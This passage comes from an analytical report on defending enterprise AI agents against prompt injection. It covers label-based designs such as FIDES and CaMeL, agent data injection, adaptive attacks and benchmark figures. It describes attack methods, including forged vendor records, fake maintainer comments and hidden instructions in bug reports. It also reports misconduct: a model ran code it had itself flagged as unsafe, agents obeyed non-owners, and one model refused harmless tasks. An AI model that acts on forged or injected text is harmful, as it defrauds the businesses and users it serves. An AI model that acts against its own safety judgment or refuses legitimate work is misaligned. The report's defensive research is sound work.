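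The March note becomes less dangerous too. In Costa and colleagues' model, data keeps its label when a tool writes it to storage, so the bank details would still be untrusted when the agent retrieved them in June. This works only if the memory system stores labels alongside the text.

A company that adopted FIDES would still have to write these rules itself. In their published tests, Costa and colleagues used a looser policy for money transfers, which checked the decision to pay but not the account or the amount. Under that policy, a quarantined model could extract the fraudster's account number into a variable, the planning model could pass the variable to the payment tool, and the transfer would go through.

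### What the guarantee covers

For integrity, the system guarantees that no tool call runs unless its labels satisfy the policy, whatever the models produce. For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues show that it can enforce explicit secrecy. This means that if the same sequence of tool calls runs on two copies of a company's systems that differ only in their secret data, everything an outsider can observe must be the same. The agent therefore can't copy a secret into a message that outsiders may read.

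Explicit secrecy doesn't cover what an outsider can work out from the agent's choice of actions. Suppose the invoice agent sends suppliers a notice of delay only when the company's bank balance is low. The notice contains no figures, but a supplier who knows this pattern can infer that the balance is low. A stronger property would rule this out, but Costa and colleagues judged it too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could in effect no longer take any action that outsiders might notice.

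These guarantees depend on several assumptions. The attacker controls only the data that tools fetch. The user's messages, the deployer's instructions, the models and the tools' descriptions are all trustworthy, and the software assigns and combines labels correctly. Several attacks described earlier fall outside these limits:

- In Microsoft's example of the bank-detail service, the attacker altered the tool's description.
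- In Anthropic's exercise, an employee pasted in a harmful prompt, which would count as a trusted request.
- A thief with the invoice agent's key can call the payment system without going through FIDES at all.

The company also has to choose the right labels. If it marks a shared folder as trusted and outsiders can add files to it, the system will correctly enforce a policy based on a wrong label. Costa and colleagues mention that a company might upgrade a document to trusted after an injection classifier has passed it, but they warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. Even when every label is correct, the agent may take the wrong action because the planning model can misunderstand an honest request.

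Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attackers' goals across simulated office, travel, banking and messaging systems. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES reduced this to 21 when it hid untrusted text but checked no policies, and to none when it also checked policies, though it also completed fewer ordinary tasks. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against the full system, but the researchers ruled them out after inspecting them by hand. They excluded cases where the policy had blocked the harmful call, where it had allowed the action, or where the attack changed only the text of an answer, for example by inserting praise for a tourist destination. Attackers could therefore still have some influence, even though no attack got past the policy.

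### Signed prompts

These designs assume that the system can tell a trusted request from an untrusted one. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) proposes using cryptographic signatures to do this. Each prompt carries a signature covering its text, its policy and the identity of the prompt it came from. When an agent breaks a request into smaller ones, each new prompt also carries the original request, and its permissions are limited to what its parent prompt, the tool and the company all allow. If the head of accounts payable forbids new accounts, no later prompt in the chain can allow them.

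Rajagopalan and Rao prove that permissions can only shrink along such a chain and that a prohibition at the start applies to every later step. They also link successive states of the agent's memory, so that inserting or deleting an entry without authority breaks the links. They report detecting every attack in a test covering six categories, with no false positives. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, and the implementation builds on MACAW, a platform he introduced in earlier work.

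A signature shows who issued a prompt and that nobody has altered it since, but not what led the agent to write it. The agent signs the prompts it generates with its own key, so if the fraudster's email misleads it into writing "pay the account ending 7719", that prompt gets a valid signature too. Only the inherited policy can then stop the payment, much as in Tallam's rule for delegated authority. For prompts that stray from the original request but break no rule, Rajagopalan and Rao suggest a probabilistic control, in which a model scores how far they have drifted. The memory chain would likewise verify the false bank details as genuine, because the agent saved them in March through an authorised operation.

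Signed prompts suit a company where many agents pass work to one another and each needs proof of where a request began. They don't replace labels on data, because agents also have to use facts from sources such as a supplier's email.

### False data and agent data injection

Those facts can be wrong. The policy above accepts an untrusted amount, so a supplier's email could lead the agent to pay £4,900 when £4,200 is due. The money would go to the right supplier, and every label would be correct. The deployer could have the payment system check the amount against the company's own purchase order. Other cases have no such record. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that if a manager asks for a summary of the week's supplier emails, one of those emails could contain an instruction to leave the summary empty. Requiring trusted data for the summary as well could prevent this, but the summary has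 to draw on what suppliers wrote.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) shows how much an attacker can do with false data alone. The attacker disguises text as information the agent has good reason to believe, such as the name of an email's sender or the result of an earlier tool call. The agent continues with its proper task but relies on the forged information.

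Their definition compares this with ordinary prompt injection. Let f be the model's output given instructions I, trusted data T and untrusted data U, and let A be the attacker's text, which always arrives inside U. In an instruction injection, the model behaves almost as if A were one of its instructions:

f(I, T, U + A) ≈ f(I + A, T, U)

In an agent data injection, it behaves almost as if A were trusted data:

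f(I, T, U + A) ≈ f(I, T + A, U)

The fraudster could send the invoice agent an email containing punctuation that seems to end the message, followed by what looks like a record from the vendor file with the account ending 7719. Conventional software would treat all of this as the body of one email, but a language model may read it as an email followed by a vendor record. In that case, the deployer's instruction to pay only accounts on file doesn't help, because the model would treat this account as on file.

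The attack can work even when the forged punctuation is wrong. Data formats such as JSON use quotation marks and brackets to separate fields, and software normally neutralises these characters when they appear inside someone's text. Choi and colleagues found that models often treated the neutralised versions as real separators. With GPT-5.2, this attack worked in 41.8% of attempts on JSON data, and it still worked in 38.8% when dollar signs replaced the quotation marks. Across six 2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the standard attack succeeded in 31% to 43% of attempts on JSON and 33% to 100% on simplified web pages.

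The attacks also worked on real products. Choi and colleagues asked Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to apply a fix that a software project's maintainer had recommended. A stranger's comment on the project contained a forged second comment under a maintainer's name, and the agents tried to run the stranger's command. On a shopping site, a product review included a fake "Read More" button with the same identifier as the real "Buy Now" button, and Claude's browser extension clicked "Buy Now". The same trick failed against ChatGPT Atlas, which gives the parts of a page random identifiers that an attacker can't predict. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

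This is a hard test for security by design, because many of the designs concentrate on keeping instructions apart from data. Choi and colleagues added 108 data injections to AgentDojo and ran them against agents built on GPT-5.2. Older instruction injections succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against any of the agents, including one with no protection beyond the model's own training. The data injections did much better:

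| Protection | Data injections that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The model's own training only | 49.1% |
| IsolateGPT, which plans before it acts | 40.7% |
| CaMeL's separate models, without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with policies, normal mode | 23.1% |
| CaMeL with policies, strict mode | 0% |

Separating the two models stopped about half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. In the rest, the forged records misled the quarantined model into returning false values, which the program then used as planned. Tracking where those values came from should have prevented this, but in CaMeL's normal mode it mostly didn't because of a programming error. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's response, the software dropped the label marking it as untrusted. Choi and colleagues reported the error to CaMeL's developers.

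Strict mode also tracks how untrusted data affects which steps the program takes. It stopped all 108 attacks, but the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks. This result supports the argument for labels more than the argument for separate models. Software labels text by where it came from, so a forged vendor record in the body of an email is still labeled untrusted, however convincing a model finds it. The normal mode result warns buyers that a proof about the design doesn't protect them from a mistake in the code. A deployer could check for this mistake by sending its own agent an invoice containing a forged vendor record and seeing whether the payment tool refuses the account.

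## Do trained models and filters withstand determined attackers?

Testing with one forged invoice may be enough for a rule, but not for a trained model or filter, which may handle a fraudster's email correctly and then fail on a reworded version. A company therefore needs to know how often the model or filter fails and whether an attacker can make it fail more often.

People who rely on the model's resistance expect failures to become rare enough to tolerate, as card companies tolerate some fraud. Critics argue that average refusal rates matter little because an attacker who studies each refusal, changes the wording and tries again will always find something that works. Both sides could agree that a model refuses 99 in 100 malicious emails and still disagree about whether it is safe.

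The acceptable success rate for attacks depends on how much damage each success does. Suppose fraudsters send the invoice agent 200 malicious invoices a year, the model obeys 3% of them, and each success costs the company £4,200. The company loses about £25,000 a year, which it might accept. The same rate would be intolerable for an agent that can read every customer's file, because one success could expose them all.

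### Two large tests in 2025

Much of the critics' evidence comes from two studies published in 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, describes a public contest in attacking AI agents. Gray Swan, a company that runs such contests, held it in spring 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 of these made an agent break its stated policy, for example by opening data without authorisation or making an illicit financial transaction.

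That is only about one attempt in 30. But the organisers collected the strongest attacks into a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART) and ran it on 19 models. Nearly all the models broke most of the policies within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, and larger and more capable models were not much safer.

The other study, *The Attacker Moves Second* by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested twelve published defences. Its 14 authors included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations. Some marked outside text or repeated the deployer's instructions, some retrained the model, and some filtered its inputs. Others added a hidden check that should fail if the input contains an injection.

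Nasr and colleagues attacked each of the twelve defences with a program that proposed an attack, scored how close it came to succeeding, kept the most promising versions and tried again. These automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The researchers also ran a contest with over 500 participants and a $20,000 prize fund, and the participants beat every defence they faced.

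These attackers had advantages a criminal might lack. They knew which defence they faced, could make many queries, and in some tests could read the model's internal numbers. Some of the defences were also designed to stop abusive users, not hostile documents. A success rate above 90% is therefore a poor estimate of what a criminal would achieve against a commercial product, but it does show that the original near-zero figures were very weak evidence that the defences could withstand a determined attacker.

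### Why fixed tests made defences look strong

Most of the original evaluations had used a fixed list of attacks, often written before the defence existed. Suppose a company trains a filter on emails with instructions hidden in white text, then tests it on 500 more emails of the same kind. The filter may catch all 500, but a fraudster who learns this will use black text instead. The company wanted to know whether an attacker could find a different kind of attack, but it tested only attacks like those the filter had seen.

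The same had happened in image recognition. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke thirteen published defences, largely by designing a new attack for each one.

A more recent case involves Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its auto mode, which became the default in August 2026, replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test it against prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and found an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for this product, which succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

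Rehberger says that "an attack does not tell the model what to do", and the web page used in this one contained no harmful instruction for a filter to find. The user asked the agent to summarise the page, and the agent met a series of small obstacles. It refused to run an unknown program, but in working around the obstacles it still ran the attacker's code. The attack succeeded in sixty to eighty per cent of a small sample. That figure is imprecise but far from zero, and nothing in the 720 earlier runs had suggested it.

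Fixed tests also become easier as they age. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, reports an attack success rate on 19 ART scenarios of 0.1% for a single attempt and still close to zero after 100. A year earlier, nearly every model had failed this benchmark. The improvement would probably stop a fraudster who copies an attack from 2025, but developers have had a year to train against attacks of that kind.

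### How small risks add up

Suppose an attacker makes k independent attempts, each with probability p of success. The probability that all k fail is (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Attempts | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 26% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

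Making a model ten times more resistant means an attacker must send about ten times as many emails for the same chance of success. Emails cost almost nothing, so critics are unimpressed when the attack success rate falls from 1% to 0.1%.

Real attempts are not independent, though. VentureBeat reports a February 2026 test in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen. Without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, eight would have been enough to raise the chance of at least one success to 79%. The actual figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

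Some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. The two later percentages match 11 and 8 successes in 14 scenarios, so all 200 attempts against the model probably failed in three of them. In a simpler case, where one of ten invoice agents obeys every malicious email and the other nine obey none, the average success rate is 10% on the first attempt and still 10% after a thousand.

However, an attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one, which raises p, while the formula keeps it constant. Attempts against different companies are also linked if their agents share a model, because the agents then share its weaknesses.

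Blocking repeat offenders can change the result a great deal. Suppose the company notices a failed attempt with probability d and blocks the sender the first time it does. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding from that address, however many emails they are willing to send, is

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

With p at 1% and d at 50%, this comes to about 2%. If the company notices only one failed attempt in 20, it rises to 17%. This is the best reply to the claim that a determined attacker always wins, because repeated attempts help much less when a failed one can get the attacker stopped. Monitoring is therefore useful even when it detects an attack that has already failed, because the company can use the alert to prevent the next one.

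The protection weakens if the attacker can return under another name. Fifty new addresses, each with a 2% chance of success, would bring the attacker's overall chance back to about 63%. A fraudster who has taken over a real supplier's mailbox can't replace it so easily, but blocking that mailbox also blocks the supplier's genuine invoices. An attacker who practises on a private copy of the product may need only one attempt against the company itself.

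### The newest figures

Developers publish many attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The results below come from tests of Anthropic's products in 2026. A dash means that the source of the quoted figure didn't give that detail.

| Model and test | Attempts | Attacks | Safeguards | Attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | Adaptive | Off | 0% |
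| Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 | Adaptive | Off | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 | Adaptive | On | 57.1% |
| Mythos Preview, ART | 100 | Collected in 2025 | — | Near zero |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, coding | 200 per scenario | Adaptive | — | 0.41% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's indirect injection test | 15 | — | — | 2.0% |
| Claude Code in auto mode | 10 per scenario | Fixed | On | 0.00% |

Most of these results can't be ranked against each other. The attack success rate against Opus 4.6 was zero in coding and 78.6% in another setting, so a company whose agent clicks through screens would learn little from the coding result. Even two coding results may not be comparable. The rate was 2.09% against the later Opus 4.8, which could mean that the newer model was weaker or that the attacks had improved.

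The 0.41% that Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, took from the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could mean two things. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the models are very hard to break. If it is the share of all attempts that worked, and attempts were independent, at least one would succeed in 56% of scenarios. The second reading is more likely, because 0.41% of scenarios could only be measured in a test with more than 200 scenarios. Even then, the true share of broken scenarios would probably be well below 56%, because successes tend to cluster in the easy ones.

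Gray Swan's indirect injection test allows a fairer comparison, because it tested several models with the same number of attempts. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 2.8% for Fable 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic also says prompt injection is the area of agent safety in which Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8. These results are good evidence of progress between models, but weaker evidence about persistent attackers, who can make many more than 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, a 2.0% success rate after 15 would rise to about 13% after 100.

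The Decoder also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. This range assumes that the scenarios fairly represent what attackers will try, but Rehberger's attack on Claude Code, also running Opus 5, was of a kind that its earlier test had not included.

OpenAI's figures show that its models resist direct injections better than indirect ones. GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI updated in October, resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The indirect figure is the one that matters for the invoice agent. Neither percentage can be compared with Anthropic's, because they don't show how many attempts an attacker had or whether the attacks adapted. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6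 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same gap between direct and indirect injections in an earlier OpenAI model.

The security company PromptArmor reports successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in the *FrontierBreach* benchmark, and says it knows of no other benchmark in which attacks on that model have succeeded. The benchmark uses long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, and checks whether the attacker achieved something harmful, such as stealing data. The results suggest that shorter and simpler tests may miss weaknesses. However, PromptArmor sells protection against risks from AI vendors, so it has a reason to look for such weaknesses.

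*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., March 2026) describes another public contest, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack counted as a success only if the agent did the harmful thing and gave the user no sign of it in its answer. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could revise their attacks as they went, which makes the contest better evidence about determined attackers than a fixed benchmark. But all of these models are now at least a generation old, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger ones since the system cards quoted above.

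### Penetration tests of two products

A model's score doesn't cover the product around it. In a penetration test, testers try to break into a whole system as a criminal would. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two such tests that their team at IBM Research ran in 2025 on proprietary agent products.

The first product is an assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, then finds the fault and suggests a fix. To attack it, an outsider needed only to be able to file a report. The testers filed one containing instructions that were invisible on the displayed page, and the project's owner then asked the assistant to handle the report. The testers were able to manipulate the fixes it recommended and make it run their own commands on the server that hosted it. From there they reached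 storage that held copies of other projects' code.

The developers had limited the assistant to a list of approved commands and banned the options they considered dangerous. But some approved commands had little-known features that could run other programs, and the filter consistently missed these because its rule did not forbid them. Deterministic controls are better than trained ones only when someone has correctly worked out what to forbid.

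The developers also argued that an owner who tagged a report for the assistant consented to whatever it did next, although the owner could not see the hidden text. They relied on the company's existing monitoring, which raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

Attackers could also learn from their failures, because the assistant posted detailed replies even when an attack failed. Anyone could practise on their own project before targeting a valuable one. Blocking an attacker after the first failed attempt on the real target would therefore have done little, since the attacker would already have made their mistakes on their own project.

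The second product let customers build their own agents. When the testers asked its model for code that would give an outside machine control of the server, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. A separate feature ran customers' code without involving the model, so improving the model could not have protected that feature. The testers also found data left over from other sessions.

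Eykholt and colleagues give no success rates, and two products are too few to represent the industry. The GitHub assistant used open models from 2025. A current model might well ignore the hidden instructions, but any attack that got past it could still exploit the server's weaknesses. The team also reviewed OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, as it stood in February 2026, to see whether practice had improved. They found many more safeguards, but its main session still ran without isolation by default, and its permissions were so complicated that users could easily set them wrongly.

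### Demonstrations and crimes

Most published attacks on enterprise agents since EchoLeak are demonstrations by researchers. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reports that the security company LayerX bypassed the guardrails of several AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. *Agents of Chaos* collects eleven case studies in which researchers put agents under pressure. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and others used computing resources without limit. Such studies can't show how often an attack would work, because researchers report the attempts that succeed.

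Criminal cases are fewer. In the largest, in August 2025, thieves stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies connect to their Salesforce customer records, and used the tokens to copy data without having to deceive a model. Google's threat intelligence team said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

Later that month, criminals published malicious versions of Nx, a tool that programmers use to build software. The code looked for AI coding agents on each victim's computer and directed them to search for passwords and other secrets. The attackers did use agents, but only after their own code was running on the machine.

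The clearest criminal use of prompt injection came in February 2026 and closely resembled IBM's first test. Cline, one of the coding tools that Uber monitors, used an AI agent to sort reports on GitHub. Security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed that an outsider could take control of that agent by filing a report, and eventually obtain the keys for publishing new versions of Cline. Eight days later, someone used a stolen key to publish an unauthorised version that installed OpenClaw on users' computers. Users downloaded this version about 4,000 times in eight hours. Khan said another person had found his test of the flaw and used it against Cline.

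Some companies use injection for marketing. Microsoft reported in the same month finding 31 companies that used "summarise with AI" buttons to plant favourable memories in assistants. This shows that ordinary businesses already find the technique easy enough to try, though few would call this use a serious crime.

This record doesn't strongly support either side. If injection were as easy as the 2025 studies suggest, one might expect more victims by now. But criminals may still find stolen keys easier to use, and many victims may never learn that an injection was the cause. Companies also rarely publish failed attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate.

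### What would settle the matter

No test can prove that an attack will never work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in a note added a few days after publication, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The warning is about alignment tests, but it applies equally to tests of prompt injection. A single successful attack doesn't disprove the developers' claims either, since they expect some failures.

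In a more useful test, skilled attackers hired for the job would spend weeks attacking a complete product, such as an invoice agent with its filters, monitoring and account blocking switched on. They would know how the defences worked and could practise on a copy. Someone other than the developer would run the test and publish every attempt, including the time and money it took. They would count results by campaign, meaning everything one attacker does to reach one goal. If 3,000 independent campaigns all failed, the true success rate would probably be below 0.1% per campaign, and a company could multiply that rate by its likely losses. That many campaigns would be expensive, though automated attackers could run many of them.

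Repeating the test on each new model would address the disagreement more directly. The developers would be right that failures can become rare enough to tolerate if the cost of a successful campaign kept rising until it exceeded what a fraudster could expect to steal. The critics would be right if new attackers kept breaking each retrained model about as cheaply as the one before, no matter how rarely a single attempt succeeded.

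## How much usefulness should be given up for security?

Companies have to decide what agents may do before anyone has run such thorough tests. Most of the limits described so far also block some legitimate work, and a company could avoid prompt injection entirely by not using agents.

### The case for restraint

In joint guidance published on 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and to expand their use in stages. They also advise companies to ask whether they need an agent at all, because simplifying or dropping a repetitive process may be safer than automating it. For example, a firm that pays the same rent every month can use a standing order.

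Their main reason is that nobody can yet check an agent's security reliably. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, small changes in wording can alter test results, tests capture only some real conditions, and models may behave differently while under evaluation. Security tools and standards are also immature, and rules written for human staff don't always suit agents. Until this improves, the agencies would put containing and reversing mistakes ahead of efficiency. They sort the risks into five categories:

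- Privilege: an agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker takes over its identity.
- Design and configuration: the company sets the agent up insecurely, for instance by checking permissions only at start-up.
- Behaviour: the agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, misleads people or obeys an attacker.
- Structure: links between agents, tools and data let one fault spread.
- Accountability: nobody can work out which agent or decision caused an outcome.

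In the agencies' structural scenario, separate agents plan a job, retrieve information and carry out the work. The failure starts without an attacker, when a small flaw in how the agents hand over tasks makes them replan repeatedly until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false results, which others accept as true. One agent selects a malicious or badly configured outside tool, and the tool's instructions compromise a second agent and expose sensitive data. Checking each part separately might not have revealed the danger. The scenario is hypothetical, and the agencies don't estimate how likely it is.

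David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, in which case waiting for better models won't remove the risk. Attacks on databases peaked around 2010, and safer defaults made them rare only after a decade of breaches. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their software, this time without an equivalent fix.

He describes one rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, as attractively simple. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An invoice agent reading a supplier's email could then do only what the supplier could do, so it couldn't make a payment or open the vendor file. The Record, a news site, reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

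### The case against refusing

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, argued in July 2026 that employees who are refused an agent will often use one anyway, leaving the security team with "zero telemetry and generally no off switch". He also warns against approving agents without controls, because a company's first serious incident would set back its whole AI programme. He wants security chiefs to decide deliberately which risks to accept, and proposes four questions to help them. The table gives his answers for Anthropic's incident-response agent and adds answers for the invoice agent.

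| Question | Anthropic's incident agent | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| What untrusted content does it read? | None; only internal logs and messages | Every supplier's email |
| What can it do, and for whom? | Read logs, post messages and create documents under its own account | Pay suppliers and send email for the finance department |
| How much harm could it do? | Post mildly sensitive log lines in a restricted channel | Pay the wrong amount or reveal a supplier's prices |
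| Can the company see what it does? | Yes, every action reaches the security team's monitoring system | Only if the company links the agent's records to the payment system's |

Clinton considers the agent-specific risk close to zero if an agent reads no untrusted content, and he would approve such an agent quickly. His first answer for the incident agent may be too confident, since server logs often contain text from outsiders. For agents that read outside text, he wants a person to review any destructive or irreversible step. An invoice agent, for example, would draft payments for someone to approve, which is close to what the agencies would accept.

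Clinton says unapproved use happens because the official route is too slow. Anthropic's compliance staff built their own agents on an internal platform where the security team could see those agents. This remedy is plausible, but the example comes from a single company that sells agents and benefits when security chiefs approve them.

Clinton's argument depends on how common unapproved use is, but he gives no figure for it. Suppose an unapproved agent causes five times the expected loss of an approved one. A ban would then increase total losses only if more than one in five would-be users ignored it. A convincing survey would need funding from someone who sells neither agents nor tools for finding them. It should also count the agents on company systems, because employees have a reason to hide unapproved use.

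### Measuring the cost with AgentDojo

To measure how much usefulness a security measure takes away, researchers give an agent the same tasks with and without it. Many use AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Costa and colleagues tested FIDES. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides 74 tools for 97 ordinary tasks, some of which need as many as 18 tool calls. In one banking task, the agent has to pay a bill saved as a text file.

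The benchmark also includes attackers' goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The researchers pair every task with every goal in the same setting, so the simulated bank's 16 tasks and nine goals produce 144 cases. The four settings together have 629. Ordinary software then checks the final state of the simulated accounts and mailboxes. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a model as the judge because an injection might manipulate that model too.

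An agent is scored separately on how many tasks it completes without an attack, how many it completes under attack, and how many attacks succeed. An agent that refused every request would stop every attack but complete no tasks.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compared several defences using GPT-4o. They included CaMeL, which writes its plan before reading outside text, and a sanitiser, a second model that removes suspicious instructions from tool results.

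| Protection | Tasks solved without an attack | Tasks solved under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Sanitiser | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |

CaMeL's figures come from its developers because Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce them. The 29-point gap between CaMeL and the unprotected agent is therefore only a rough estimate of the usefulness lost. The sanitiser appears to offer a better trade-off, but it is a probabilistic control that was tested against a fixed set of attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also consider AgentDojo's attacks weak.

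Attacks also disrupt ordinary work, so the unprotected agent's score falls sharply when they are present. On these figures, CaMeL would complete more tasks than the unprotected agent only if about 87% of tasks contained an attack. Attacks are not that common in any ordinary mailbox, so the reason to use CaMeL has to be the losses it prevents.

CaMeL did worse in a later comparison. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL's released software solved 29 of the 97 tasks and stopped all 629 attacks. The paper's own system, which lets the agent keep choosing steps as it works, solved 59 tasks but did not stop every attack. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival's software than their own, so the adaptation may explain some of the gap.

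Security also requires more computing. CaMeL's developers report that it needs about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an ordinary agent. If an invoice cost 3p to process, CaMeL would raise that to about 8p, which is trivial beside a £4,200 payment but could matter for an agent that sorts millions of messages. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) surveyed 41 defences and found that 33 need additional computing.

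### Newer results

These designs give up less usefulness with stronger models, though not consistently. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in October on systems where a main agent delegates work to specialised ones. They used AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, and a version of AgentDojo they had divided among several agents. The table shows the share of tasks the systems solved when not under attack.

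| Test and model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssetOpsBench, GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| AssetOpsBench, Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| AssetOpsBench, GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Divided AgentDojo, GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Divided AgentDojo, Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| Divided AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |

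GPT-5.5 lost far less usefulness than the older GPT-4.1. But a more capable model doesn't guarantee a small loss, since Fable 5 lost 21 points on AssetOpsBench. Fable 5 also tended to refuse harmless tasks on the divided AgentDojo, perhaps because it associated the setting with attacks, and this partly explains its low scores there.

The last column covers a weakness that appears when agents work together. Suppose the main agent puts text from a supplier's email into its request to a payment agent. The payment agent treats the whole request as trusted, so instructions that a fraudster put in the email can change its plan, even though both agents run CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with an extension that sends instructions and outside data separately. Averaged over five models, the attack success rate per attacked task was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and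 zero with the extension.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test even without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL prevented no attacks and lowered the model's score on ordinary work by 13 to 21 points. But the test used fixed attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence that the model can resist adaptive ones.

They also ran CaMeL without any policies on the data that may enter a tool call. Those policies would stop a payment to a fraudster's account, but they can also greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL with and without them on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, attempting each task three times with GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 runs without the policy checks and 18 with them. The sample is small, and each figure has a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points,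 but with a second model the number of completed runs also fell, from 34 to 18. Garby and colleagues also report that another system, TypeGuard, completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 messaging tasks without similar policies and 8 when its developers turned them on.

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori that keeps its checks on and still completed 36 of the 48 runs. Its planning model may declare in advance that a particular piece of outside data is acceptable for a sensitive action, much as someone in finance would after ringing a supplier. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

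### The tasks that fail

Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined happened because the agent had to settle its plan before seeing the data. For example, an invoice might mention a credit note that the agent needs to look up. An ordinary agent would add a step to do this, but CaMeL can take that step only if its program already allows for it. The agent may also fail to notice when it receives the wrong information. When a helper agent couldn't find records for the requested dates, it sometimes returned records for nearby dates, and the main program used those.

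The survey of 41 defences likewise found that most cannot support tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads. AgentDojo may understate this loss of usefulness. *AgentDyn* (Li and Wen, 2026) points out that existing benchmarks lack open-ended tasks and helpful instructions from third parties. A defence could therefore score well by making the invoice agent ignore every request from suppliers, including reasonable ones. Li and Wen wrote 60 harder tasks that include helpful third-party instructions, along with 560 attack cases.

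Agents that operate a computer through its screen have even more to anticipate, such as cookie notices, moved buttons and pages that fail to load. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026), the planning model wrote branches for these possibilities in advance. The average program grew to 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches on AgentDojo. The design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, and attackers could still use a fake cookie notice to send the agent down a branch that the planner had written for real ones.

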